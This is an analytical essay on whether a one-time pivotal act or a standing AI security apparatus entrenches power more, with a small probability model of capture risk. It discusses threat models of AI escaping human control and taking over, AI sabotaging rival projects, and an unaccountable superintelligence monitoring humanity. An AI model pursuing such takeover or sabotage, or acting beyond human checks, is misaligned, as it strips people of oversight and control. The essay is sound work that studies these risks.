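# A One-Time Decisive Act or a Standing AI Security Apparatus: Which Entrenches Power More

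## The one-time act, the standing defence, and the argument that compares them

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher. People who use the term usually imagine a small group carrying out the act once, with the help of an AI of limited scope. In 2019, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, sketched a second proposal, in which many AI systems, each with a bounded job, would keep up a defence of the world for as long as the danger lasted.

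Both the act and the defence would give someone extraordinary power, but there is an argument that the act is less worrying in this respect because it ends. The defence needs an institution that keeps watching people and can force them to stop what they are doing, and that institution may never go away. On this argument, the defence would entrench power more, meaning that whoever held the power would be more likely to keep it and harder to remove.

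### The danger behind both proposals

The one-time act and the standing defence start from the same worry, that a single company, government or group of enthusiasts could build a very capable AI that escapes human control, and everyone else's good behaviour would not help. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that because the chips AI runs on are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, actors with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power will be able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do more or less any intellectual work. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, restraint by every big power would only delay this, and preventing it would take a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

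Building a safe AI is not enough by itself, because a safe system may do nothing to stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky gives the example of a sponge, which is perfectly safe but would not prevent this.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, is far more hopeful about where AI leads, but he agrees that unless something constrains the whole system, advanced AI will let people build things that are "radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes". He also thinks it unrealistic to keep such capability in a box, because research spreads across many groups and there will be more AI outside any box than inside it.

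How long others would have to react if a country broke a ban on superintelligence depends a good deal on hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises the worry that the country could build superintelligence quickly if AI chips still existed. Without the chips and their supply chain, it might need a decade or more. The authors nonetheless think that strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce it, would be enough with the chips left in place. Eliminating the chips and their supply chain is roughly the one-time act discussed here, and monitoring them is roughly the standing defence, though under a treaty governments would consent to either.

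### What makes an act pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky's entry in an online encyclopedia, defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky calls the definition guarded because he expects people to stretch it, and the long timescale limits what qualifies. For example, a sealed AI that can only prove mathematical theorems chosen in advance is not pivotal under this definition, because it leaves the world in the same danger as before. Somebody will still argue that it is pivotal because it advances mathematics, which helps research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend).

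The entry likens AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. A black ace represents a superintelligence that ruins everything, and a red ace represents one that goes well. Raising the share of red aces among those left in the deck from one in ten to nine in ten is pivotal, but dealing one per cent more slowly is not.

The word "pivotal" used to cover disasters too, such as an AI taking over the universe, and researchers kept finding that they had no precise term for the winning moves alone. In late 2021 an editor rewrote the entry, with Yudkowsky's agreement, so that pivotal acts are only the good ones and the bad ones are existential catastrophes. The change matters a lot when reading earlier claims about how hard "pivotal" events are, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it.

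Yudkowsky wants to use the concept to ask less of the AI. A system that grasped human values completely and could take charge of the future would be extremely hard to get right, so he looks for an act big enough to be decisive but narrow enough that an AI made for that act alone would be much safer to build. This would be a limited "Task AGI", which carries out particular jobs for its operators. The jobs on Arbital's list vary in how much they impose on other people. One is to scan the brains of human researchers and run the copies at high speed. In the worked example, fifty researchers are copied and sped up 10,000 times, so that a century of work on alignment would take under four days. Another is to prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. Copying the researchers need not coerce anybody, but preventing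 everyone on Earth from building something almost certainly does.

The best-known example is coercive. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the case "burn all GPUs", meaning the graphics processing units on which developers train and run most AI. He does not advocate it. He imagines a swarm of nanomachines that hunts down chips in the open environment, which he considers needlessly hard to align. He offers the case as a mild overestimate of the power an act would need to stop somebody else from destroying the world six months or three years later. He also uses it to test proposals for making AI safe, by asking whether they would work on a system strong enough to shut down every GPU in the world. He thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail this test.

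Yudkowsky also insists that nothing milder would work, because an AI that is safe only because it is weak could not stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. On his account, whoever performs a pivotal act must at that moment be running a system that could kill everybody, and whose good design is all that keeps it from doing so. For the question of power, control of such a system matters more than what happens to the chips.

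The definition doesn't require a pivotal act to be quick or to end. Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case, though this would be an ongoing institution rather than a single deed. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who objects to institutions planning pivotal acts at all, distinguishes a deed from a long effort more sharply in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Critch treats a pivotal act as a single, large, world-changing act, and contrasts it with a process in which many people and institutions reach the same result, which takes more coordination.

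### Drexler's defence

In his report, Drexler argues for picturing advanced AI as a collection of AI services, systems that each perform bounded tasks, rather than as a single mind with aims. These tasks can include developing further services. A translation system, for example, may need broad knowledge of the world to translate well, but its task is only to translate. Drexler treats agents, which pursue goals over time, as one kind of product among others.

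Drexler bases his case for defence on a distinction between a powerful ability and a superpower, drawing on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only when its holder substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one party can have a given superpower at any time. Drexler points out that an ability can be enormous by present standards and still confer no such advantage if everyone else has something comparable. Preparation therefore matters a great deal. He notes that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security, and a superintelligent hacker would gain little advantage in a world that ran on them.

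Section 32 of the report outlines a plan based on this, which Drexler calls an abstract sketch, "not a map of a road or a destination". World order already depends on defensive services, from neighbourhood police to arms control, but much of what counts as defence can also be used to attack. Deterrence relies on offensive weapons, and when rivals see those weapons, an arms race follows. Drexler imagines impartial, purely defensive services strong enough to guarantee physical security whatever hostile people or AI systems may want. He describes four steps for getting there.

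The work begins with a design contest in which AI systems on a red team devise attacks and others on a blue team devise defences. Drexler would run the contest in physical simulations that give attackers the benefit of the doubt on quality and defenders as large an advantage in quantity as the designers like. The aim is to learn what it takes to block attacks with an ample margin. He admits that a thorough job would require knowing, at least on paper, nearly everything that anyone could ever build.

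The defences that did best then go into service before the threats arrive, with more computing power and hardware than they should need.

The next step is ongoing surveillance. Drexler wants enough physical information about untrustworthy actors to set a reliable ceiling on the harm they could do, with the worst attacks from the design contest as a guide to what to look for. The remaining step, also ongoing, is to apply security measures that forestall the threats. He allows that crude measures might need strong interventions, or tight limits on the physical resources people may hold, but says well-designed ones "could presumably employ milder interventions and constraints". He does not say what the milder measures would be.

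The contest and the deployment can finish, but Drexler labels the surveillance and the security measures "ongoing" and doesn't say when or under what condition they would stop, or who would run them. He holds that automated research is compatible with many independent developers, and also with a steep acceleration that leaves one leader far ahead, so either one owner or fifty would fit his model. A standing apparatus is a lasting institution that uses AI services to watch for dangerous AI or weapons and stops them, by force if needed. It is thus an addition to his text, one way of carrying out steps he assigned to no one. The questions he names and sets aside include physical enforcement, "the entrenchment of constitutional orders" and how far different legal frameworks could coexist.

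Section 32.7 of the same report argues against an extremely powerful AI that takes control of the world and runs it according to human values, a proposal that a reader could easily confuse with the pivotal act. Drexler argues that nobody can define human values in a way that people would generally accept, that nobody can build a system that people would trust to optimise the world, and that powerful actors who saw the takeover coming would move first. A limited AI that does one job largely avoids the problem of defining values, which is much of the reason for wanting one. The objection about powerful actors still applies, because a government that learned of a plan to destroy its chips would have strong reason to raid the laboratory.

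Drexler reviewed the report after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He judged that its abstract model fitted recent AI quite well, even though language models were nothing like the specialised systems he had anticipated. They are general systems that people adapt to particular jobs. He also conceded that general agents looked easier to develop than he had thought, and that somebody would probably build them. He did not review section 32, which contains the defence plan, or the sections around it, because he considered them outside his focus or too broad and forward-looking.

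People now run general models as agents, alone or in large teams, often on software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes a future in which many agents, each with its own objectives, negotiate on people's behalf. Drexler still holds, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that people can steer superintelligent capability through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. He may be right, but whether the defending systems count as services or agents makes little difference to who ends up with power, provided that they follow instructions, because the power then lies with whoever gives the instructions.

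### The argument in three premises

The argument that compares the two proposals runs as follows.

1. A decisive act ends.
2. Defence by AI services needs a permanent institution able to coerce.
3. A lasting ability to coerce entrenches power more than a finished act does.

So defence by AI services entrenches power more than a decisive act.

The steps fit together, but much depends on what "ends" means. It can mean that the act is over, or that the people who did it can no longer do anything similar. A group that burned every GPU may still own the machine it used to do so.

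Neither Yudkowsky nor Drexler makes this argument. Yudkowsky writes that the AI must be able to do "some single very large thing", but he is describing a technical task and doesn't compare it with what an institution would leave behind. The other parts of the argument appear separately, mostly in work by people arguing for something else.

The claim that defence needs coercion has the most support. Charlie Steiner, in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of short posts, reads Drexler's report as leading to a "totalitarian police state". He thinks long-term stability probably requires ending both the current freedom to build AI and unfiltered access to superintelligent systems. In his account, the people who already hold power will get the AI services and use them to keep things as they are, though he still prefers this to extinction. One reader asked why any of this was specific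 to AI services, when every system that prevents people from building rogue AI seems to imply the same. That question seriously weakens the comparison, because a pivotal act such as burning chips is also such a system.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, reaches a similarly grim set of options. He expects well-behaved AIs to fail as defenders in many scenarios, partly because attack is easier than defence and partly because people would not trust them enough to let them work. The remaining options may be forcible prevention of out-of-control AGIs, friendly AIs that humans cannot correct, or a massive defence system.

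In one scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the one-time act and the standing apparatus are the same thing. An American company solves the main technical problems of alignment in the 2030s, and its superhuman AI is then tasked with setting up a global monitoring regime. The paper says some such regime "seems inevitable" if humanity develops powerful AI and avoids catastrophe. If that is right, a decisive act is at most a way to found the standing institution, which leaves little to compare between the two.

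The best reason to fear lasting coercion comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters never waver, but permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters. If a world government had no rival states and used AI to enforce its constitution, that constitution could last for an extremely long time. But the paper describes two ways such a government could arise. Major powers might agree to set one up, or power might become so concentrated that one party ends up governing. A group that had just carried out a decisive act would be well placed to govern in the second way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also warns about small groups, saying that perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology, with few mechanisms to prevent "permanent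 authoritarian lock-in".

An exchange under the 2023 post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* comes closest to the whole argument. The post compares three ways of making sure that nobody ever builds an unsafe AI: an aligned AI that performs a pivotal act, regulation of hardware or data for as long as necessary, and AI defences that can beat any attacker. It favours regulation but notes that the categories overlap, since a state that carried out a pivotal act would in effect be regulating by extreme and illegal means. It also mentions in passing that an AI might have to keep melting chips indefinitely for the act to work.

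One participant denied that defence requires a ban. Aligned AI that ran industry and security forces could get so far ahead that any later rival would have almost no chance. It could block biological weapons with physical barriers, detection and sterilisation, and find software flaws before attackers with fewer resources did, all without violating any state's sovereignty. On this view, the need to enforce a ban comes almost entirely from failures of alignment. The post's author doubted that the public would tolerate anything so powerful. Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, also wants protection without a centre of power that could be abused. He proposes systems that fix in advance who may see which information and that allow permission to be withdrawn.

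Another commenter under the 2023 post came close to making the full case against a standing apparatus. The commenter argued that a regime able to guarantee permanently that nobody builds unauthorised AI would have to be far more stable than any state so far, and that this stability could lock in a society that most liberal democracies would find worse than their own. The commenter could not picture an institution with such reach whose masters would be unable to turn on dissidents. But the commenter never claimed that a pivotal act would be better, and somebody else in the discussion doubted that anyone with that sort of power would stop at one act. The post's author replied that people would keep their democracies and their freedom of expression, and that only some industries and researchers would face restrictions. This reply described how people would live under the regime, while the commenter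 was concerned with how long it could last and whether anyone could get rid of it.

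## What counts as entrenched power, and how to compare it

People who worry about a standing security institution may object that it can coerce people, that it does coerce them, that nobody can stop it when it does, or that nobody can get rid of it. The same objections can apply to the group behind a decisive act. The argument's third premise treats a lasting ability to coerce as entrenched power, but strong institutions are not always hard to remove, though they often are. Most armies are strong enough to overthrow their governments at any time, yet in stable democracies ministers still dismiss generals without much trouble.

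### Capability, use and checks

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts from the ancient Roman view that a slave with an indulgent master is still a slave. He argues that one agent dominates another's choice by having the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but who lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker has latitude but no liberty, because the employer still ultimately decides whether the worker can speak without being fired.

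By this standard, an armed institution may dominate everyone without ever having raided anyone if nothing outside it constrains it. The traditional word for this objectionable kind of power is "arbitrary". Pettit uses it to mean roughly "unchecked", without implying that the holder behaves badly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), a survey of the field, explains that philosophers in Pettit's tradition do not accept self-restraint as a check on power, because a ruler who promises to use power gently still has it. If they are right, a group that burned the world's chips does not reduce its power by sincerely intending never to do anything like it again.

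Other philosophers think this makes domination too common to be worth complaining about, because nearly everyone has the power to harm somebody. A carer, for example, could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Marilyn Friedman would therefore count only actual or attempted interference as domination. The usual reply is that a power matters only if its holder could use it without risking punishment, and the carer could not.

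That seems a good reply for carers, who live under a state far stronger than they are. It offers little reassurance about decisive power, the ability to impose one's will on all rivals combined, because nobody outside a group with that power is strong enough to punish it. For such a group, having the capability is almost the same as being free of outside checks. An effective check has to be in place before the power is complete, or has to divide the power among people who could refuse to use it together.

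### Being hard to remove

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines entrenchment, at its most general, as political change being harder than it otherwise would or should be. A law can last a long time without being entrenched. Laws against murder, for example, are very old, but a majority would pass them again tomorrow. Social Security, the American state pension, may be entrenched. Many people think it survives because it created a powerful lobby of beneficiaries, which could now defeat a majority that wanted something else.

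Saying that something is harder to change requires a baseline, and Levinson and Sachs find two in common use. The first is what a present majority wants, and the second is how hard the arrangement was to create. The two often lead to the same judgment, but they can lead to different ones for the proposals here.

Suppose the major powers spend ten years negotiating a security organisation that only all of them together can dissolve. It is entrenched by the majority standard, because a majority that wanted to end it could not. It is not entrenched by the standard of being harder to undo than to do, because ending it is no harder than founding it was. Now suppose a dozen people end the world's chip production in one night, and restarting it would take the agreement of most governments. Production is far harder to restart than it was to stop, so the shutdown is entrenched by the second standard,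 and also by the majority standard if most people want production to resume.

Power can also be entrenched without written rules that protect it. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply limited the ability of public-sector unions, which generally support Democrats, to take part in politics, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. This changed no election law, but Levinson and Sachs treat it as a way of staying in office. They call it functional entrenchment, as opposed to formal entrenchment through constitutions and voting rules. Similarly, a security institution's charter could let a parliament close it by simple majority, but few members would dare to vote for closure if only the institution's staff knew which laboratories were dangerous.

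It also matters whether the thing that is hard to remove is a person, a rule or an office. A party that rigs electoral district boundaries entrenches people. A statute that forbids its own repeal entrenches a rule. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) uses the word only in this second sense, which excludes officials who protect themselves from challengers. A security institution can also entrench an office. Its director may leave after five years, as the law requires, while a successor inherits the full power to raid any laboratory on Earth.

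The sociologist Paul Starr uses the word "entrenched" neutrally. In *Democracy's Long Game*, a Public Books interview about his book on entrenchment, he says that the rule of law and social protection can become entrenched, just as privilege can. An entrenched limit on presidential terms, for instance, stops presidents from entrenching themselves. A permanent rule therefore gives someone lasting power only to the extent that they get to decide what the rule means and who has broken it.

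### Lock-in and power concentration

Writers on AI more often speak of lock-in, which differs from entrenched power because it can happen without putting anyone in charge of the world. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Their examples include human extinction, and many independent groups setting out to colonise space in different directions, if this makes global coordination permanently infeasible.

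Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid an earlier definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, on which lock-in makes key aspects of civilisation's future "almost impossible to change". That definition requires saying for whom change is impossible. If people build machines that are averse to certain changes, it is unclear whether the machines count among those who could make those changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this problem by defining lock-in only in terms of probabilities. However, they admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current opinions in place from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so.

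They also point out that an institution can be stable against some things but not others. If only certain people's decisions could change its values, it would be "stable in the face of everything but those people's decisions". This description fits both a security institution controlled by a small clique and one that answers only to voters. They think stability that leaves room for democratic voting or moral reflection could well be good.

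Formation Research, an organisation that works on lock-in, ties the term more closely to stability. In *What is lock-in*, it treats a lock-in risk as the chance that some feature of the world, usually a harmful part of human culture, becomes fixed for a long time.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls the word awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course but won't. He also doesn't think persistence alone captures the idea. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, its system of government might change dramatically over time, yet which country it had been could still matter in the very long run.

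He prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. He sees lock-in as a high degree of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp threshold.

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act requires a large positive difference a billion years later, so every such act has effects of roughly this kind. Path-dependence therefore can't be what makes a standing defence worse than an act. The objection to a standing defence has to be about who holds power over other people afterwards, and whether anyone can take it from them. MacAskill cares more about which values last than about whether a particular person or regime does. He allows that a world dictator might later cede power, though he thinks a dictator may well want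 to keep it indefinitely.

His essay also shows that the majority standard fails when rulers have manufactured the preferences that keep them in office. Levinson and Sachs take people's political preferences as given, however people came to have them. MacAskill expects that a dictator with advanced AI could design citizens who endorse the regime, and would then not need to watch them. A majority would support the dictator at every election, so by the majority standard the dictator's power would not be entrenched.

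Stead and Hobbs combine several of these elements in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026). In their definition, AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, creating "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The actor or group must also use that power to disempower people, and the disempowerment must become entrenched. An institution that could disempower everyone but never does would therefore fall outside the definition, although Pettit would object to it if nothing external restrained it.

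Rose Hadshar uses a less demanding definition in her *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She describes a small group amassing "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else", but does not require that the power last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because one also has to explain why the available means of correction fail.

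Stead and Hobbs list several ways AI might entrench power. Leaders may no longer need the generals and senior officials who could otherwise turn on them, or ordinary people's work and military service. One actor's lead in AI may grow so large that no rival can challenge it, or a society may become unable to do without its AI systems. Such a lead seems the bigger worry after a decisive act, while dependence seems worse with a standing defence, since a society that has relied on one for thirty years may have no other protection.

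### Three test cases

Suppose a group uses a machine to destroy the world's AI chips, permanently bans making more, and then retires. If the members give up the machine, no person is entrenched. The ban may still be, and if it holds, it is also a clear case of lock-in. But if the members keep access to the machine, they could still interfere at will, so by Pettit's standard they dominate everyone.

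Splitting up would not necessarily help. The political theorist Frank Lovett, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, uses the term "latent team" for people who have solved, or are about to solve, the problems of acting together. People who have carried out a decisive act together would be an excellent example.

Unless somebody enforces the ban, it will last only until somebody rebuilds a chip factory. But enforcing it requires an office with the power to coerce, which would remain after the group retires. The supposedly finished act would then have left a standing institution behind, so it would no longer contrast with one.

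An armed inspectorate that could shut down any laboratory in the world, but has never had to, entrenches nobody if voters can dismiss it and the vote works. It is then under an outside check and easy to remove, however long it lasts. It might survive for a century only because people keep wanting it, like the law against murder.

The weak point is the vote, because an inspectorate that can overpower every army can also ignore an election unless the people who would have to carry out its orders refuse. And if one country's citizens control an inspectorate that watches the whole planet, everyone else lives under a power they cannot check. Even a worldwide vote might not protect AI researchers, who are a small minority and the people the inspectorate would mostly be watching. Under the majority standard, none of this would count as entrenchment as long as most voters were content.

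The hardest case is a ban enforced by machines that nobody can alter, including the people who built them. The builders may have been tyrannical when they switched the machines on, but they are now bound by the ban like everyone else. The machines entrench a rule about as firmly as a rule can be entrenched, but they don't entrench any person or office.

Pettit and Lovett hold that domination requires a dominator, so on their view nobody is dominated here unless the machines count as agents with wills of their own. Some philosophers disagree and think that social structures can dominate people without any particular master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions warehouse workers whose hours and jobs depend on an algorithm whose decisions they typically have no way to contest. The machines are clearly a case of lock-in by the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*. They fit Stead and Hobbs's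 definition less well, because it is hard to name the small group that holds the power.

To compare the one-time act with the standing defence, it seems best to count lasting power held by people or offices, and to treat rules that nobody controls as a separate concern. Otherwise an act could look better simply because the people who carried it out had built their wishes into such rules and then left.

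### A simple model

A decisive act and a standing institution can be compared using a distinction that the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits to Bostrom. A step risk comes from moving into a new state, and generally does not grow with the time the move takes. A state risk comes from being in a state, so it adds up for as long as one stays there, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. A decisive act mostly carries a step risk, that the people behind it will not give up their power afterwards. A standing institution carries a state risk, that somebody will seize it in any given year.

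The model below counts only one bad outcome, in which some group gains decisive power that nobody can check or take away. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured.

For the act, let q be the chance that the group actually hands over its decisive power to others, rather than just promising to. The chance that it keeps the power is then 1 − q. If the danger returns and somebody has to act n times, with the same independent chance of a handover each time, the chance that at least one group keeps its power is 1 − q^n.

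For the institution, let c be the yearly rate of capture, in which its powers pass irreversibly to people whom nobody can check or dismiss. Let a be the yearly rate at which it closes lawfully before anyone has captured it. While it is still under control, it can leave that condition in either way, at a combined rate of c + a. The chance that it is still running under control after T years is therefore e^(−(c+a)T). Of the times that it does leave, a share of c/(c+a) are captures, so the chance of capture by year T is:

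c/(c+a) × (1 − e^(−(c+a)T))

This is a standard formula for two competing events with constant rates. *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data* applies it to COVID-19 patients, with death in hospital in place of capture and discharge in place of closure.

Take a handover chance of 80% and a period of fifty years.

| Arrangement | Chance of lasting, unchecked power by year 50 |
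|---|---|
| One act | 20% |
| Five acts | 67% |
| Institution, 1% yearly capture, no lawful closure | 39% |
| Institution, 1% yearly capture, 5% yearly closure | 16% |
| One act that founds an institution with 1% yearly capture and no closure | 51% |

On these numbers, the argument holds when a single act is compared with an institution that can never close. It fails if the act has to be done five times, or if the institution has a decent chance of closing lawfully. The last row covers the possibility that a decisive act mainly serves to set up a monitoring regime. The people who carry out the act might keep the power, and if they hand it over, somebody might capture the regime later, so the two risks combine.

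Without lawful closure, the act and the institution tie when the institution's annual capture rate is c = −ln(q)/T, or about 0.45% here. This is a demanding target, roughly one capture in every 220 years of operation. With lawful closure at 5% a year, the institution could have a capture rate of about 1.3% a year and still do no worse than the act. The result is very sensitive to q, the chance of a handover. If q were only 50%, the tie without closure would come at about 1.4% a year, and at 95% it would come at 0.1%.

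The comparison depends on the time horizon as well as the rates. With c at 1% and no closure, the institution is safer than the one-time act for its first twenty-two years and riskier after that. If it never closes, the chance of capture approaches certainty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a similar point about society as a whole: if it has a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state, we should expect it to enter one eventually. With lawful closure, the risk instead levels off at c/(c+a), or about 17% with the figures in the table.

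The rates probably would not stay constant. MacAskill describes leaders of a world government who can at first count on only ten years in power, but who use those years to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If an institution's leaders did this, it would become easier to capture and harder to close each year. Good oversight might have the opposite effect if the riskiest years were the early ones, before anyone had tested the checks.

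The two rates may also not be independent, because officials who expect a parliament to close their institution have a motive to seize it first. A group that has handed over its power once might be more likely to hand it over the next time than a group with no known record of doing so, in which case the figure for five acts is too high.

The model is also somewhat biased against the act. It treats captured power as permanent and, in effect, does the same for kept power, although those who carried out the act might lose power as rivals recovered. If holders of either kind of power have a 2% chance of losing it each year, the chance that somebody still has it in year 50 falls from 20% to about 7% for one act, and from 39% to about 24% for an institution that cannot close. The chance falls by a larger proportion for the act because any power kept after it has the full fifty years in which to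 fade.

A more serious problem is that the model omits what happens if protection fails. With closure at 5% a year, the institution has closed lawfully by year 50 in about 79% of cases. This is an excellent result if the danger has passed by then. But closure is also counted as a success in the model if the danger remains and voters have removed the only thing that was stopping someone from building an AI that escapes human control.

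## Whether a decisive act is ever finished

If the effects of a decisive act wear off while the danger remains, everyone is left exposed, just as they would be if a security institution closed too soon. Somebody then has to act again or stop people from undoing the first act's effects. Whether a decisive act is ever finished therefore depends largely on what it leaves behind. Some proposed acts would destroy equipment, which people can rebuild. Others would leave a self-maintaining barrier, change who can solve the problem, or found a government.

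### After the chips are gone

The standard example of a decisive act, burning every GPU, leaves out what happens afterward. In the comments under Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), which argues against AI developers planning such acts, one reader asked what a team is supposed to do once it has melted the chips and every government on Earth regards it as an enemy. The reader concluded that the team would, in effect, have to become a world government.

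Another reader replied that melting the chips would not be a pivotal act, because the team would also need a way to prevent new ones from being made. This reader didn't think the team would necessarily need an army for that. The AI could run propaganda, which might avoid provoking governments, or it could make nanomachines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate and do little else. The first reader answered that this was the point, because an act that worked would have to include preventing new chips.

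The two readers mostly disagree about a word. The destruction alone could be over in a night, but whatever stops the rebuilding could not.

*We should think about the pivotal act again*, an EA Forum post from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about the dangers of AI, makes the same point more strongly. It argues that people would rise up if they were forbidden to make GPUs and not told why, so burning the chips has an unstated second part, suppressing humanity forever. "Forever" seems too strong, because the suppression would need to last only until people could build advanced AI safely. But a group that had planned to act for one night would still end up governing for years.

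The post proposes a gentler act, in which an AI about to improve itself very rapidly would demonstrate what it could do, explain the danger, harm nobody and switch itself off. People would then decide for themselves whether to regulate AI. Of all the options, this act most clearly ends, provided the AI's owners don't switch it back on. But it would protect the world only through the laws that followed, which somebody would have to enforce. The demonstration would also have to convince nearly every government, since one that went ahead could be enough to cause the disaster.

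### Barriers that maintain themselves

If nanomachines kept destroying chips on their own, nobody would need to patrol. If nobody could alter them either, they would entrench a rule without entrenching anyone's power. However, the hope expressed on Arbital is that blocking hostile superintelligences will be necessary "only temporarily", so there would need to be some way for the nanomachines to stop.

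If the builders keep a switch, they can lift the barrier only for their friends, so they hold decisive power for as long as the machines work. Setting a timer instead would require them to guess how long alignment research will take. The machines could perhaps judge for themselves when the danger had passed, but people who want a limited AI are trying to avoid asking it to make such broad judgments.

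A commenter under Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) suggests building a less exotic barrier into the chips themselves. Each new chip would contain a counter that advances as the chip runs and that nobody can reset. The chip would work only with a certificate valid for that chip and a certain range of its counter. Someone who took the chip apart could learn how it checks certificates but still couldn't forge one. If an army seized a warehouse of these chips, they would stop working once their certificates ran out. Designers could spread the checking circuits across the whole chip, which would make it impractical to tamper with millions of chips.

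Herd, who writes about aligning AI agents, replied that he would be shocked if any chip could resist a technically skilled state that had it in its hands. Even if the locks hold, somebody has to keep issuing the certificates every month, and could shut down most of the world's advanced computing by stopping. The commenter would have the parties to an international treaty do this job together. That might be a good arrangement, but it requires an office with enormous power that stays open for as long as the barrier is needed.

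### Changing who can solve the problem

Arbital's proposal to copy fifty researchers and run the copies 10,000 times faster would instead shorten the time for which the world needs protection. Even if the copies needed a century of their own time, nobody would have to hold back rival developers for more than a few days.

Arbital also lists enhancing human intelligence enough that the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive now. This would presumably take much longer, since the enhanced people would think at roughly normal speed and might first have to grow up.

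According to Arbital, the copying would not by itself save the world, because the researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail. If they succeeded, somebody would still have to persuade every other developer to use the solution, or build an AI that stops those who don't, so another act might well have to follow.

The copies would also remain. Officials could hardly supervise fifty people who do a year's work in under an hour. The copies could monitor every AI project in the world and intervene whenever one looked dangerous, which would make them an effective standing apparatus. To end the act in the stronger sense, so that those who carried it out could not do anything similar again, someone would have to switch the copies off or slow them down. The copies may object to this, since they are people or something close to it.

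### Sabotage, then monitoring

Arbital counts a world government with a powerful monitoring regime as only a borderline pivotal act. Herd's scenario leads to something similar, though it starts with what looks much more like a single act. He assumes that developers solve alignment, in the sense that an AGI does what the people in charge tell it to, and that AI improves fairly gradually, so the leading system can't just send out nanomachines. It would have to break into rivals' software and sabotage their projects, then set up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. He worries that this could fail or escalate into nuclear war.

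Holding back also seems dangerous to Herd. More and more people would get AGIs able to improve themselves, and the first to hide, build up strength and attack would probably win. He expects the least scrupulous person to move first. One reader saw a conflict, because the abilities that let a first attacker win would also make a pivotal act feasible. An attacker who could not stop others from building a new AI would not keep their advantage for long. Herd agreed, and after the discussion he concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky.

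In the best outcome Herd could picture, the government that controls the first AGI announces a worldwide moratorium and promises to share the benefits. It uses the AGI to find and sabotage projects in other countries, with as little force as possible. Later the government works out how to give an AI good values and launches a superintelligence that answers to nobody. Copies of this superintelligence then monitor all of humanity to stop people from building AGIs that it hasn't certified. Herd expects people to be having too much fun to mind. The monitoring continues for as long as there are people, even though the sabotage ends.

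Another commenter pointed out that people use "pivotal act" to mean either gaining control of the world forever or preventing any other AGI from gaining control for the foreseeable future. The second might be much easier. It would also impose much less on people, because a group that only blocks rivals doesn't need to tell anyone how to farm, worship or vote.

This is a real difference in what people would have to put up with, but it may not be much of a difference in power. Another commenter thought that an AI strong enough for a pivotal act would probably also be strong enough to enforce one party's dominance over everyone, perhaps persistently. If so, a group that only blocks rivals is choosing to use a small part of its power. Pettit's employer, who lets a worker speak but could silence them at any time, is in much the same position.

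### How long the effect has to last

Let D be the number of years until the world no longer needs protection, because people know how to build advanced AI safely and everyone who could build it does so safely. Let L be the number of years for which an act, on its own, keeps everyone from building dangerous AI. If L is at least as long as D, the people who carried out the act can disband. If L is shorter, somebody has to repeat the act, for a total of D/L acts, rounded up, or police AI development for the remaining years.

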